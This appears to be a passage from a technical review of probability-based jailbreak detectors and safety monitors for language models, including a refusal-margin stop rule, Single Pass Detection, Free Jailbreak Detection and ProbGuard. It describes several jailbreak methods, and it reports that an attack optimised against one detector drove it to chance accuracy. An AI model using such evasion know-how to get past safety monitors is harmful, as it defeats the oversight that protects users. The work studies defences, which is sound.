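| Mistral-7B | 0.905 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.728 | 0.551 |

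The correlation between the two signals also varies by model. A falling margin should accompany a hidden state that points more towards refusal, and in ten of the twelve conditions it did. The correlation was strong on Llama, averaging about 0.7 to 0.8 in magnitude over the first steps, but on Qwen it had the wrong sign for two of the three attacks. All four models share one English phrase list, and these results suggest that it fits Llama well and Qwen badly. Park and colleagues expect that a phrase list built for Qwen would recover more.

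Probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states, can do much better than 0.826 on other tasks. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one on the state at the last token of the prompt, before Llama-3.1-8B began its reply. It predicted whether the reply would be unsafe with an AUC of 0.983, or 0.973 on harmful requests alone. The prompts varied whether a request looked like part of an evaluation, so this was a different test from Park and colleagues' jailbreaks. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes that caught at least 99.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, another public set. On a further set of harmful requests, these probes kept high recall when the requests were plain but missed a substantial fraction of the same requests inside jailbreak templates.

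*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes an experiment that rules out the possibility that such a probe only recognises the prompt. The experiment sampled 100 replies to a single jailbreak prompt from each of three models, and some replies complied while others refused. In some of the models, a linear readout of the internal activations could tell the two outcomes apart during generation.

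The choice of baseline can greatly change how large a method's advantage appears. Li and colleagues found that a probe's AUC was 0.40 higher than that of a simple pattern-matching refusal detector but, in another comparison, 0.01 lower than that of the best safety classifier. Park and colleagues' keyword baseline is also simple. A fairer baseline would be a trained classifier that reads the partial text, which needs even less access to the model than the margin does.

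*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) makes that kind of comparison for probes, on replies from Qwen2.5-32B. On complete replies, text classifiers reached AUCs of 0.995 and 0.996, and four probes reached 0.965 to 0.982. When detection ran while the reply was still being written, the best probe flagged 91.3% of harmful replies, typically 14% of the way through, and wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe ones. A text classifier built for streaming flagged 94.8% of harmful replies, typically 3% of the way through, and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. Probes need much less additional compute because the model has already computed the hidden states. The margin has the same advantage, since the model computes its logits anyway, so the reason to prefer it to a text classifier is probably compute more than accuracy.

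### The stop rule, and what its 0.0% means

Park and colleagues' stop rule waits for five tokens. If the margin has not fallen below zero by then, the monitor stops the reply and substitutes a standard refusal; otherwise the reply continues. The rule treats an early negative margin as evidence that the model's own safety training is taking effect.

It lowered the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, which means that it stopped about two thirds of the successful attacks. The effect varied enormously:

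| Model | GCG | DeepInception | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3% → 1.7% | 55.0% → 8.3% | 5.0% → 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7% → 53.3% | 80.0% → 0.0% | 5.0% → 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.7% → 8.3% | 58.3% → 5.0% | 40.0% → 40.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.3% → 11.7% | 38.3% → 0.0% | 18.3% → 18.3% |

The rule stopped no successful multi-turn attack on any model. On Qwen with GCG, crossing time is close to chance at telling successes from failures, yet the rule stopped almost nine in ten successes, presumably by halting most replies whether or not the attack had worked. Park and colleagues describe the rule as least selective in the group of conditions that showed the largest drops.

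The rule had a false-halt rate of 0.0% on harmless questions with no attack format, so the margin must have fallen below zero within five tokens in every reply. This is strange, because a model should not be refusing questions about cooking or grammar. If a negative margin meant refusal, the margin would have stayed positive in most of these replies and the rule would have halted them. The top ten refusal tokens therefore often outscore the top ten compliance tokens even when the model is not refusing. This may be because the refusal lexicon includes common words such as "I", "not" and "to".

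Other figures from the same experiments support this. Harmless requests in GCG format had a negative mean margin over the whole reply on Llama (−0.53), Mistral (−0.52) and Qwen (−0.60). On Mistral and Qwen, harmful requests in that format had positive means, so replies to harmless requests looked more like refusals than replies to harmful ones did. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the sign of the margin on harmless prompts mostly reflects the prompt's format.

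Whether the margin is positive also depends on how it is computed. On Llama with the multi-turn attack, 36% of steps have a positive margin if the monitor averages five tokens per lexicon, 27% if it averages ten and 12% if it averages 50. Adding more compliance phrases to the lexicon raised the mean margin on one set of prompts from −1.44 to +0.52. The AUC hardly changed, so the shift matters little for a detector that only ranks replies, but it can change the decisions of a rule that acts at zero.

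The 0.0% therefore shows that plain questions fall on the permitted side of a somewhat arbitrary threshold, but it is not evidence that the margin can identify harmless requests. Park and colleagues report neither the number of plain questions nor their margins. They describe the rate as holding across all twelve conditions, but plain questions have no attack format, so only the model can vary, which leaves four distinct conditions.

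Harmless requests in attack format are the harder test because they differ from the attacks only in lacking harmful content. The rule halted 46.0% of them and two thirds of the successful attacks, so it separated the two only modestly.

Park and colleagues also tried a gate that allows a halt only if the margin before generation is below 6.3. False halts fell to 12.6%, and the share of successful attacks stopped fell to 43%. The gate barely helped Mistral, where false halts stayed at 44.4%. Mistral's harmless prompts start with average margins between 3.1 and 5.3, already under the threshold. Qwen's start near 12.7, and its false halts fell to zero. A single raw threshold does not suit models whose margins are on such different scales.

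A monitor would avoid some of these problems if it halted on signs of harm rather than on the absence of signs of refusal. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) averages the hidden states of the first few reply tokens and halts generation if a probe classifies them as harmful. It tested this defence together with a second one that acts on the prompt, against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the reply. The attacks' success rate fell from 68% to 8% on Mistral and from 53% to 0% on Llama. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) smooths its probe's score over a sliding window so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. Similarly, Park and colleagues required two negative margins in a row, which slightly raised the pooled AUC of crossing time, from 0.784 to 0.791.

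The five-token window would need to change for models that reason before they answer, because the first five tokens would be part of the reasoning. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured how strongly each layer pushes six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models towards refusal words. The push stayed weak throughout the reasoning and jumped just before the first word of the visible answer. A rule that looks for early refusal evidence would have to start counting tokens at the visible answer.

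### Cutting the vocabulary to the top k

To simulate an ordinary interface, Park and colleagues kept the k highest of Llama-3.1-8B's full logits at each step and set the rest to minus infinity. They then recomputed the margin from the lexicon tokens that remained and compared it with the margin from the full logits. They used 60 prompts for each attack and six values of k.

In the table, "correlation" is measured between the two series of margins, "error" is the average absolute difference between them in logits, and "same sign" is the share of steps on which both margins have the same sign. The last two columns show how much of each lexicon was still on the list, with the equivalent number of tokens in brackets, out of 51 for refusal and 52 for compliance.

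| Attack | k | Correlation | Error | Same sign | Refusal tokens left | Compliance tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | 5 | −0.199 | 5.023 | 63.7% | 1.2% (0.6) | 0.6% (0.3) |
| Multi-turn | 10 | −0.108 | 4.779 | 66.1% | 1.9% (1.0) | 1.0% (0.5) |
| Multi-turn | 20 | −0.120 | 4.254 | 57.6% | 2.7% (1.4) | 1.9% (1.0) |
| Multi-turn | 50 | 0.111 | 2.899 | 57.6% | 5.1% (2.6) | 3.8% (2.0) |
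| Multi-turn | 100 | 0.319 | 2.503 | 58.6% | 7.5% (3.8) | 5.4% (2.8) |
| Multi-turn | 200 | 0.472 | 2.236 | 61.9% | 10.6% (5.4) | 7.5% (3.9) |
| GCG | 5 | −0.106 | 4.489 | 47.7% | 1.5% (0.8) | 0.8% (0.4) |
| GCG | 10 | −0.071 | 4.442 | 52.0% | 2.3% (1.2) | 1.5% (0.8) |
| GCG | 20 | −0.009 | 3.817 | 56.4% | 3.2% (1.6) | 2.6% (1.4) |
| GCG | 50 | −0.059 | 3.406 | 53.8% | 5.2% (2.7) | 4.3% (2.2) |
| GCG | 100 | −0.051 | 3.108 | 54.1% | 7.6% (3.9) | 6.3% (3.3) |
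| GCG | 200 | 0.042 | 2.674 | 58.8% | 10.9% (5.6) | 8.5% (4.4) |
| DeepInception | 5 | 0.121 | 5.638 | 47.0% | 0.7% (0.4) | 0.5% (0.3) |
| DeepInception | 10 | −0.089 | 7.107 | 44.5% | 1.5% (0.8) | 0.8% (0.4) |
| DeepInception | 20 | −0.072 | 6.022 | 52.3% | 2.0% (1.0) | 1.5% (0.8) |
| DeepInception | 50 | 0.117 | 4.651 | 61.2% | 2.9% (1.5) | 3.1% (1.6) |
| DeepInception | 100 | 0.231 | 3.561 | 67.0% | 4.3% (2.2) | 4.6% (2.4) |
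| DeepInception | 200 | 0.387 | 2.773 | 67.3% | 6.5% (3.3) | 6.5% (3.4) |

The formula needs ten refusal tokens, but a list of 20 tokens retains only one or two, and a list of 200 retains only three to six. The correlation is close to zero for all three attacks at 20 tokens and at most 0.472 at 200.

The errors are large compared with the margin. At 20 tokens they average between 3.8 and 6.0, whereas Llama's mean margins on these attacks are −1.42 for multi-turn, −0.99 for GCG and −0.11 for DeepInception. Margins at individual steps are further from zero than these means, but an average error of 4 to 6 is still large enough to obscure most of them.

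Agreement about the sign is weaker than it looks. On Llama with the multi-turn attack, 73% of steps have a negative margin, so always answering "negative" would be right more often than any list length in the table. The 20-token list is right 57.6% of the time.

Much of the problem comes from averaging. With most of the lexicon missing from the list, the mean covers one or two high-scoring tokens instead of ten, and it can move in the wrong direction. Suppose "I" is the only refusal token on the list, with a log-probability of −0.1, so the refusal mean is also −0.1. If "Sorry" then rises enough to enter the list at −7, the model leans slightly more towards refusing, but the mean falls to −3.55. This may be why several of the correlations are negative.

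Park and colleagues suggest instead that the results with GCG are poor because its optimised suffixes spread probability over unusual tokens, so lexicon tokens rarely reach the list. Their survival figures don't support this, because GCG has the highest survival of the three attacks at every list length, for both lexicons.

### What the simulation leaves open

A top-k list cannot determine the margin when lexicon tokens are missing from it, which follows from the arithmetic and does not depend on the simulation. In the simulation, which used one real model, so many tokens were missing that the problem was severe even at list lengths well beyond 20. Park and colleagues conclude that standard top-k outputs are insufficient for computing the margin reliably, and they are right for this formula.

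Short lists might still support a jailbreak detector. Park and colleagues report how closely the truncated margin follows the full one, but not its AUC. A distorted signal can still separate successful attacks from failed ones if the distortion differs between the two groups, and these figures don't show whether it does. The survival rates are also averages over steps, while the stop rule depends on the first five tokens. Refusal words probably appear on the list much more often at the start of a reply than in the middle.

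Park and colleagues also do not explain what value the program used when no tokens from a lexicon remained. At k = 5, an average of 0.3 compliance tokens remained per step under the multi-turn attack, so at least two thirds of the steps must have had none, and the mean of no tokens is undefined. The value used for those steps could affect every number in the rows for short lists.

They also handled missing tokens only by leaving them out. A more careful estimator would use the ceiling on each missing token's probability to report a range for the margin, and would give no sign when the range includes zero. This would not recover the margin, but it would prevent a monitor from acting on a number the list does not support. The tests also covered only Llama-3.1-8B, with 60 prompts per attack, so they are weak evidence about models that spread their probability differently.

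Other formulas for the same contrast depend much less on rare tokens. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* adds up the probabilities of a few refusal tokens and takes the log-odds, the logarithm of that total divided by the remaining probability. For Llama 3 the set has one member, "I". Weng and colleagues use the logarithm of the total for refusal words minus the logarithm of the total for compliance words:

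$$\log\sum_{r\in R} e^{z_r} - \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c}$$

The most likely tokens dominate each sum. In the earlier example of a 20-token list, the total probability of the refusal lexicon lay between 0.002 and 0.007, so its logarithm lies between −6.21 and −4.96, a range of 1.25. The mean of ten log-probabilities had no lower limit. The contrast that uses these sums is bounded if the list includes at least one token from each lexicon, and unbounded otherwise.

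Entropy doesn't need a lexicon. On a set of 60 Llama replies, Park and colleagues found an AUC of 0.898 for entropy and 0.932 for the mean margin. They computed entropy from the full vocabulary, but a top-k list usually determines it to within a narrow range. The set is too small to rank the two signals, but the results suggest that a user with only a short top-k list could keep much of the information.

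### How few tokens might be enough

Log-probabilities for the 103 lexicon tokens are enough to compute the margin, and an interface might need to return far fewer. Park and colleagues recomputed the margin on 60 Llama replies with a five-entry lexicon: "Sorry", "illegal", "harmful", "Sure" and "Step 1". The mean margin had an AUC of 0.978, compared with 0.971 for the full lexicon.

This subset contained very few successful attacks. The reported AUCs are all consistent with five successes and 55 failures, or 275 success-failure pairs. On those counts, the five-entry lexicon would have ranked 269 pairs correctly and the full lexicon 267, so the difference is meaningless. With only five successes, one unusual reply could noticeably change either figure. Park and colleagues treat the result as a sanity check. Llama is also the model on which the margin works best, and nobody has shown that five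 entries would be enough on Qwen, where even the full lexicon is weak.

The five entries also correspond to more than five tokens. Each word has a form with a leading space and a form without one, and "Step 1" includes a digit, so the interface would have to return perhaps a dozen values at each step. The stop rule would also need a new threshold, because the average margin before generation is −2.61 with the short lexicon. Most replies would cross zero at the first token, and the rule would halt almost nothing.

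On some models, a single value for the first token of a reply may be nearly enough to distinguish refusals from other replies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that "I" opened 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's 3,713 refusals and 1.7% of its other replies, while "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of Qwen3-8B's refusals and 0.8% of its other replies. The prompts were direct questions, and a jailbreak can change how a model opens its reply. Park and colleagues found that counting their lexicon's words in finished replies to DeepInception prompts did no better than chance, because those replies often avoid the usual refusal phrases.

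*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a lower AUC for a very small lexicon. It scored prompts by the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B would begin its reply with "I can't", which takes one value for each of three consecutive tokens, plus a variant for the curly apostrophe. The phrase covered about 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled prompts, and the score had an AUC of 0.764 on a balanced sample. This AUC cannot be compared directly with Park and colleagues' 0.784 because the model and prompts differ, but it comes from a much larger set than the 0.978 does.

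A user can collect any of these values from an open model. For closed models, Park and colleagues suggest probing with logit bias, a setting that can push a chosen token onto the list and reveal its score.

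## Jailbreak detectors that work from a few visible probabilities

A detector that looks only at the probabilities, and not at which tokens they belong to, does not need data on rare tokens. When a model answers an ordinary question, it usually puts nearly all the probability for its first token on one or two options. A successful jailbreak often changes this pattern, and the change is visible in a top-k list. Two methods from 2025 use this change to detect jailbreaks and worked on closed OpenAI models, although their accuracy varies a lot with the model and the type of attack.

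### Fifty tokens at five positions

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of a reply. Its input is the negative log-probability of each token, normalised over the whole vocabulary, which gives 250 numbers per prompt and does not include the tokens themselves. In the earlier five-token example, the numbers for the first position would be 0.44, 1.44, 2.44, 3.44 and 5.44.

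Single Pass Detection uses a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, to label the prompt as an attack or as harmless. The method gets its name because it doesn't need a second reply or a second language model. It does need the scores for the fifth position, which exist only after the model has written four tokens, so an operator would have to hold those tokens back.

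Candogan and colleagues used GCG and three other kinds of attack. AutoDAN evolves long, readable role-play instructions, PAIR has another language model write and refine the prompt, and PAP rewrites the request using persuasion techniques. Every attack in the data had already succeeded against the model under test. The harmless prompts were general requests from AlpacaEval and factual questions from QNLI.

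On Llama 2, the method caught 1,098 of 1,100 attacks and flagged less than 0.1% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna 13B, an open chatbot with weaker safety training, it caught 93.7% of attacks and flagged 11.8% of harmless prompts.

The classifier mostly learns the patterns of particular families of attack. On Vicuna, a version trained only on GCG caught 98% of GCG attacks, 5% of PAIR attacks and no AutoDAN attacks. A version trained only on AutoDAN caught 98.5% of AutoDAN attacks and no GCG attacks. However, a version trained on PAIR caught 84% of PAP attacks, and both methods use a language model to write the prompt. An operator can retrain the classifier in seconds, but only after collecting examples of a new kind of attack.

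Harmless prompts unlike those in the training data can also cause false alarms. The Vicuna classifier flagged 67.6% of a set of programming tasks that were not in its training data. Adding 200 such tasks to the training data cut this to 8.6%. The Llama 2 classifier flagged only 0.2% of the same tasks without the added examples.

The detector is not triggered just because a reply opens with "Sure, here is", the opening that GCG and AutoDAN optimise for. Candogan and colleagues asked Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless prompts with that phrase, which it did 96.5% of the time. With this instruction, the false-positive rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%.

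### Five tokens at twenty-five positions

For OpenAI's models, Candogan and colleagues had only the five most likely tokens at each position. They made up for this by reading 25 positions instead of five, and rescaled the five probabilities at each position to add up to 1. The classifier then receives 125 numbers. They also ran this reduced version on the two open models, so its cost can be compared directly:

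| Model | Attacks tested | Full version: caught | Full version: false positives | Reduced version: caught | Reduced version: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1,100 | 99.8% | under 0.1% | 100% | 0.54% |
| Vicuna | 875 | 93.7% | 11.8% | 78.86% | 14.06% |
| GPT-3.5 | 250 | – | – | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 40 | – | – | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | – | – | 91.2% | 13.33% |

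The reduced version did almost as well as the full one on Llama 2, but on Vicuna it missed 185 attacks, compared with 55 for the full version. The two versions differ in the length of the list, the number of positions and the normalisation, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these changes. Another test on Vicuna suggests that the length of the list matters most. Detection was considerably lower with fewer than 20 tokens per position, and beyond some point longer lists made no difference. A list of 20 might therefore recover much of the loss.

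The rescaling may also have discarded useful information, because it erases the tail mass. Reading 25 positions requires the operator to delay the first sentence or so of every reply.

The GPT-4 result is weak evidence because it comes from so few attacks. The classifier was trained on 15 attacks and caught 34 of the 40 in the test, or 85%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 93%. It caught all 25 AutoDAN attacks but only nine of the 15 GCG attacks. The larger GPT-3.5 test showed a similar pattern, with detection rates of 98% for AutoDAN and 71% for GCG.

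For most operators, false positives would be the bigger problem. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, a detector with the GPT-4 rates would flag about 110 harmless prompts for every attack it caught. That could be acceptable for choosing which prompts get a more resource-intensive check, but not for refusing prompts.

Full access to Vicuna would have prevented most of these false alarms. When Candogan and colleagues gave the classifier hidden states instead of log-probabilities, false positives fell from 12.5% to 0.25% on AlpacaEval and from 11.65% to zero on QNLI. Detection improved for three of the four attacks but fell from 84% to 64% for PAP, which had only 25 test prompts. The false alarms therefore occurred because the top probabilities didn't contain enough information, not because the harmless prompts were inherently hard to classify.

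The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024. Candogan and colleagues also ran the full version on Llama 3, from 2024, where it detected 98% of 50 GCG attacks and 85% of 20 PAIR attacks, with a false positive rate of about 2%. These figures may not hold for models of late 2026, many of which write out reasoning before the first token of the answer.

### One probability for the first token

Chen and colleagues' method, Free Jailbreak Detection, uses only the top probability for the first token and flags a prompt when it is low. To widen the gap between jailbreaks and harmless prompts, the method also applies the temperature rescaling described earlier and places a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before the user's prompt.

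The instruction should make the model more confident about harmless prompts and have less effect on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak draws most of the model's attention, so the instruction has little influence. An analysis of Vicuna 7B supports this, because the instruction contributed more to the first token when the prompt was harmless.

They tested each addition separately on two attacks. One was AutoDAN, and the other was Cipher, which uses a role description and enciphered examples to get around safety training. The table gives AUCs for the 7B versions of three open models:

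| Attack | Model | Neither | Temperature only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 0.874 | 0.887 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 0.162 | 0.171 | 0.786 | 0.796 |
| AutoDAN | Guanaco | 0.659 | 0.708 | 0.845 | 0.895 |
| Cipher | Llama 2 | 0.921 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.990 |
| Cipher | Vicuna | 0.640 | 0.797 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| Cipher | Guanaco | 0.483 | 0.491 | 0.817 | 0.830 |

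Most of the improvement comes from the instruction, and temperature rescaling then adds between 0.006 and 0.050. This helps users of top-k lists, because the instruction needs no access to scores, while rescaling at a temperature above 1 depends on the tail that those lists leave out.

The AUC of 0.162 for AutoDAN on Vicuna is far below chance, so the attack usually made the model more confident than a harmless prompt did. This is probably because AutoDAN optimises for a fixed opening, and a very effective attack makes that opening almost certain. GCG has the same target, and with temperature rescaling alone its AUC is 0.994 on Llama 2 and 0.030 on Vicuna. Reversing the rule for Vicuna would make the detector miss Cipher, which lowers the model's confidence, so no single threshold on raw confidence can catch both kinds of attack.

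The instruction fixes much of this, but not all of it. Against GCG attacks on Vicuna 7B, the complete method has an AUC of 0.725. A simple filter that measures how improbable the prompt's text is reaches 0.986, because GCG's strings look like gibberish.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on ChatGPT-3.5, using attacks built on open models. Its AUC was 0.955 for attacks from Vicuna, 0.950 for those from Llama 2 and 0.943 for those from Guanaco. SmoothLLM, a defence that makes ten altered copies of each prompt and compares the replies, scored clearly lower on the first two sets (0.894 and 0.833) and the same on the third (0.943). The new method also needed only a fraction of the computation.

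The paper does not explain how the researchers rescaled the ChatGPT probabilities. It notes only that the interface returns probabilities for generated tokens. Its appendix lists the best temperature for each of six open models, from 0.35 to 1.98, but none for ChatGPT-3.5. The researchers may have left the temperature at 1 or rescaled only the probabilities they received.

The choice probably made little difference to the results. Two of the six temperatures are below 1, where the tail hardly matters, and Llama 2 7B's is only 1.25. In the earlier example of a 20-token list, the tail would add between 0.03 and 0.15 to the denominator at temperature 1.25, compared with 0.84 from the top token alone. At temperature 2, the tail could add up to 25.3.

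Without rescaling and under greedy decoding, the method needs only the log-probability of the chosen token. Precision could still be a problem. Chen and colleagues give an example from Llama 2 in which the top token has a probability of 0.9999777 for a harmless prompt and 0.9999807 for a jailbreak. An interface that rounded probabilities to four decimal places would return 1 for both.

An attacker who knows about the detector can optimise an attack to evade it. Chen and colleagues did this with GCG, and the detector's AUC on Vicuna 7B fell to 0.476, slightly worse than guessing. When they optimised the attacks on Llama 2 or Guanaco and then used them on Vicuna, the AUC stayed around 0.9. Candogan and colleagues tried something similar on Llama 2, requiring the attack to keep the model's output distribution close to the one for harmless prompts. They found no successful attack within 500 steps,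 whereas ordinary GCG usually needed between 20 and 300. However, the failure of one search method on one well-defended model is weaker evidence than a successful evasion. The transfer results are more relevant to closed models, because an outside attacker cannot compute the gradients that GCG needs.

### What the detectors cannot tell from the shape

Both methods work with short lists because they identify probabilities by rank, and the most likely token is always on the list, whatever word it is. The toxic-prompt detector that Hu and colleagues built in 2024 instead applies a sparse logistic regression to the logits of the first reply token. The regression gives weights to particular tokens in the vocabulary, and a top-k list may omit some of them.

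Ignoring which word each probability belongs to also loses information. If "Here" and "Sorry" swapped logits in the five-token example, the most likely opening would change from compliance to refusal, but the sorted probabilities would be identical, so neither detector could distinguish the two cases using that position alone. A firm refusal and a confident harmful answer can therefore produce the same score.

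The experiments do not show how much this matters, because they mainly compare successful attacks with harmless prompts. Park and colleagues instead asked whether their margin separates successful attacks from failed ones. A detector that responds to the unusual wording of jailbreak prompts could do very well on the first comparison and badly on the second. This may be acceptable for blocking attacks, since a failed jailbreak is rarely a prompt worth answering, but it would be a serious flaw in a tool for measuring how close a model came to complying.

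Both detectors also classify each prompt only once, Free Jailbreak Detection at the first token and Single Pass Detection after five or 25 positions. Neither tracks the balance between refusal and compliance through the rest of the reply. Chen and colleagues tried averaging the top probability over up to ten tokens, which improved detection for some models and attacks but made AutoDAN harder to detect on all three models they tested.

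### Entropy in other monitors

Entropy summarises the same shape in one number, and researchers have used it to look for other kinds of failure. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use it to predict whether a model's short factual answer is correct. They take the 100 most likely tokens at the first meaningful position of the answer, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

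$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled list. A score of 1 means that all the probability is on one token, and 0 means that all 100 are equally likely.

Across two sets of questions and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this score had a mean AUC of 0.820. Sampling ten more answers and checking how many agreed in meaning had a mean AUC of 0.793 and required about eleven times as much generation. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so the two methods perform roughly equally well. Gabriel and Wang did not test lists shorter than 100. Their score also misses false answers that the model gives with high confidence, for much the same reason that raw confidence misses AutoDAN on Vicuna.

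A monitor can also track entropy through the whole reply. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, did this for a small model solving mathematics problems. Their monitor scores overlapping windows of 64 tokens and accumulates evidence that the reasoning has gone wrong. When the total crosses a threshold, the program deletes the recent text and regenerates it with different settings.

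Low entropy can mean that the model is making steady progress or that it is stuck in a loop. Comparing entropy with the log-probability of the chosen token doesn't distinguish these cases. When a model samples from its own distribution, the token's expected log-probability is exactly minus the entropy, and in a confident loop both are close to zero. Ettifouri and colleagues therefore combine entropy and log-probability with measures of repeated phrases and sudden changes in entropy.

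The complete system raised accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 54.73% to 56.40%, a gain of 1.67 percentage points (95% interval 0.47 to 2.80). It did not improve accuracy on the harder Omni-MATH test (16.67% without the system, 16.60% with it). In a smaller comparison on MATH-500, a monitor that used only repetition gained 0.8 points and the full monitor gained 1.0, so the probability signals probably contributed little.

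*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) studies jailbreaks by converting the hidden states of intermediate layers into next-token distributions and tracking how their entropy changes from token to token. This might reveal patterns that the final layer's distribution no longer contains, but it requires access to the model's hidden states.

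## ProbGuard: estimating risk from the fifty most likely tokens

ProbGuard, which Huang and colleagues published in August 2026, uses both tokens and their probabilities, whereas the two jailbreak detectors above use only the probabilities. It is a separate language model that reads the user's prompt and the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first few steps of a reply, and predicts how likely the reply is to be unsafe. After ten steps, it could stop nearly all the jailbreaks in its tests. Most of its accuracy seems to come from how Huang and colleagues trained it, and fairly little from the extra probabilities.

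### What the guard predicts and what it reads

Most guards label a text as safe or unsafe. Since the opening of a reply often doesn't settle which it will be, ProbGuard predicts a probability:

$$C_k = \Pr(\text{the full reply is unsafe} \mid \text{the prompt and the first } k \text{ steps})$$

To estimate this number for training, Huang and colleagues let the model finish the reply 16 times from the same point, at temperature 1 and for up to 512 tokens. A judge model labels each reply, and the share of unsafe ones is the target. If four are unsafe, the target is 0.25.

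The guard's input comes from the top-50 lists. At each step, a program does the following:

1. It renormalises the 50 probabilities.
2. It turns each token back into text and splits that text into the guard's own tokens, because the two models may have different vocabularies.
3. It looks up the embedding of each of these tokens, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the guard. If one original token became several, it averages their embeddings.
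4. It averages the 50 results, weighted by probability.

At each step, the guard reads one vector in place of an ordinary token. If the list gave "Here" 70% and "Sorry" 30%, the vector would lie between their embeddings, closer to "Here". The vector does not show which of the two the model wrote. Since the guard needs no hidden states, an operator can use it with models of different designs.

Huang and colleagues trained the guard on 3,000 harmful prompts, with openings of 5 to 15 tokens. The main version is built on Qwen3-8B, and smaller versions have 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

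### Results after ten steps

Huang and colleagues tested how well ProbGuard protected Qwen3-8B against 1,200 attacks, using six kinds of jailbreak on 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from HarmBench. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 53.83% on AdvBench and 37.83% on HarmBench. With ProbGuard, it was 0.83% and 0.67%. Overall, 550 attacks succeeded without a defence, 29 (2.42%) with Llama Guard 3, the best of the other defences, and 9 (0.75%) with ProbGuard. With the smallest version of ProbGuard, 34 succeeded.

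Llama Guard 3 was at a disadvantage because its developers built it to judge complete replies, and here it received only the opening. More importantly, the paper gives no false-alarm rate for harmless requests. Huang and colleagues set every guard's threshold by maximising F1, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, on held-out prompts, but those prompts came from a data set about harmful requests. Any guard can lower the attack success rate by stopping more replies, so the difference between 9 and 29 attacks does not show that ProbGuard is the better guard for ordinary traffic.

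The calibration test measures how accurate the predicted probabilities are, mainly with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the target. Lower scores are better. On 1,000 prompts from the PKU data set, with Qwen3-8B as the protected model, ProbGuard scored 0.0141 after ten steps, while the best of 13 other methods scored 0.1151. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and data set, with values between 0.0043 and 0.0690.

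Roughly a third of the remaining 0.0141 error is random noise in the targets, which no guard could have predicted. Huang and colleagues compared targets from 16 continuations with targets from 128 and found a root-mean-square difference of 0.0711, or about 0.005 when squared.

### How much the extra probabilities add

Huang and colleagues also trained a version on the same targets that reads only the written tokens. The table compares the two versions on the PKU prompts. It also gives the lowest Brier score among the 13 other methods, and the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE is the gap between the average prediction and the average target within a band of predictions, averaged over ten bands.

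| Protected model | Best other method, Brier | Written tokens, Brier | Distributions, Brier | Written tokens, ECE | Distributions, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1151 | 0.0159 | 0.0141 | 0.0179 | 0.0249 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.0881 | 0.0286 | 0.0227 | 0.0409 | 0.0275 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.0101 | 0.0055 | 0.0043 | 0.0058 | 0.0070 |

The distributions lower the Brier score by 11% on Qwen, 21% on Llama and 22% on Gemma. The square root of the score, a typical error in the predicted risk, falls from 12.6 to 11.9 percentage points on Qwen, from 16.9 to 15.1 on Llama and from 7.4 to 6.6 on Gemma. The improvement is modest, and the ECE gets worse on two of the three models.

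The written-token version, which needs only text, achieves 98% of ProbGuard's total advantage over the best other method on Qwen, 91% on Llama and 79% on Gemma. An operator without log-probabilities could therefore get most of the benefit. The main difference from the other guards is probably that ProbGuard is trained on sampled continuations, which teaches it to predict exactly the quantity that the test measures.

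One reason to expect a small effect is that, for a given model, the prompt and the tokens written so far already determine the probabilities of everything that can follow. The lists only save the guard from inferring how that particular model behaves. This may be why they help more on Llama and Gemma, since Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B for training in this comparison, which prepared the guard less well for the other two models. They do not report how many attacks the written-token version would have stopped.

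### Why fifty tokens can be enough

ProbGuard works at a list length where the compliance-refusal margin had almost no correlation with its true value. The reason lies in what each of them measures. Let $r_i$ be the probability that the reply ends up unsafe if the next token is $i$. The current risk is then a sum weighted by probability:

$$C = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

As with any probability-weighted score, the tokens missing from the list $L$ can add at most the tail mass $m$:

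$$\sum_{i\in L} p_i r_i \;\le\; C \;\le\; \sum_{i\in L} p_i r_i + m$$

Suppose a list of 50 tokens leaves out 0.002 of the probability. "Here" has a probability of 0.30 and leads to an unsafe reply 90% of the time. "I" has a probability of 0.65 and leads to an unsafe reply 2% of the time. The other 48 listed tokens share 0.048, with an average risk of 25%. The listed tokens contribute 0.270 + 0.013 + 0.012 = 0.295, and the missing tokens can add at most 0.002, so the risk lies between 29.5% and 29.7%.

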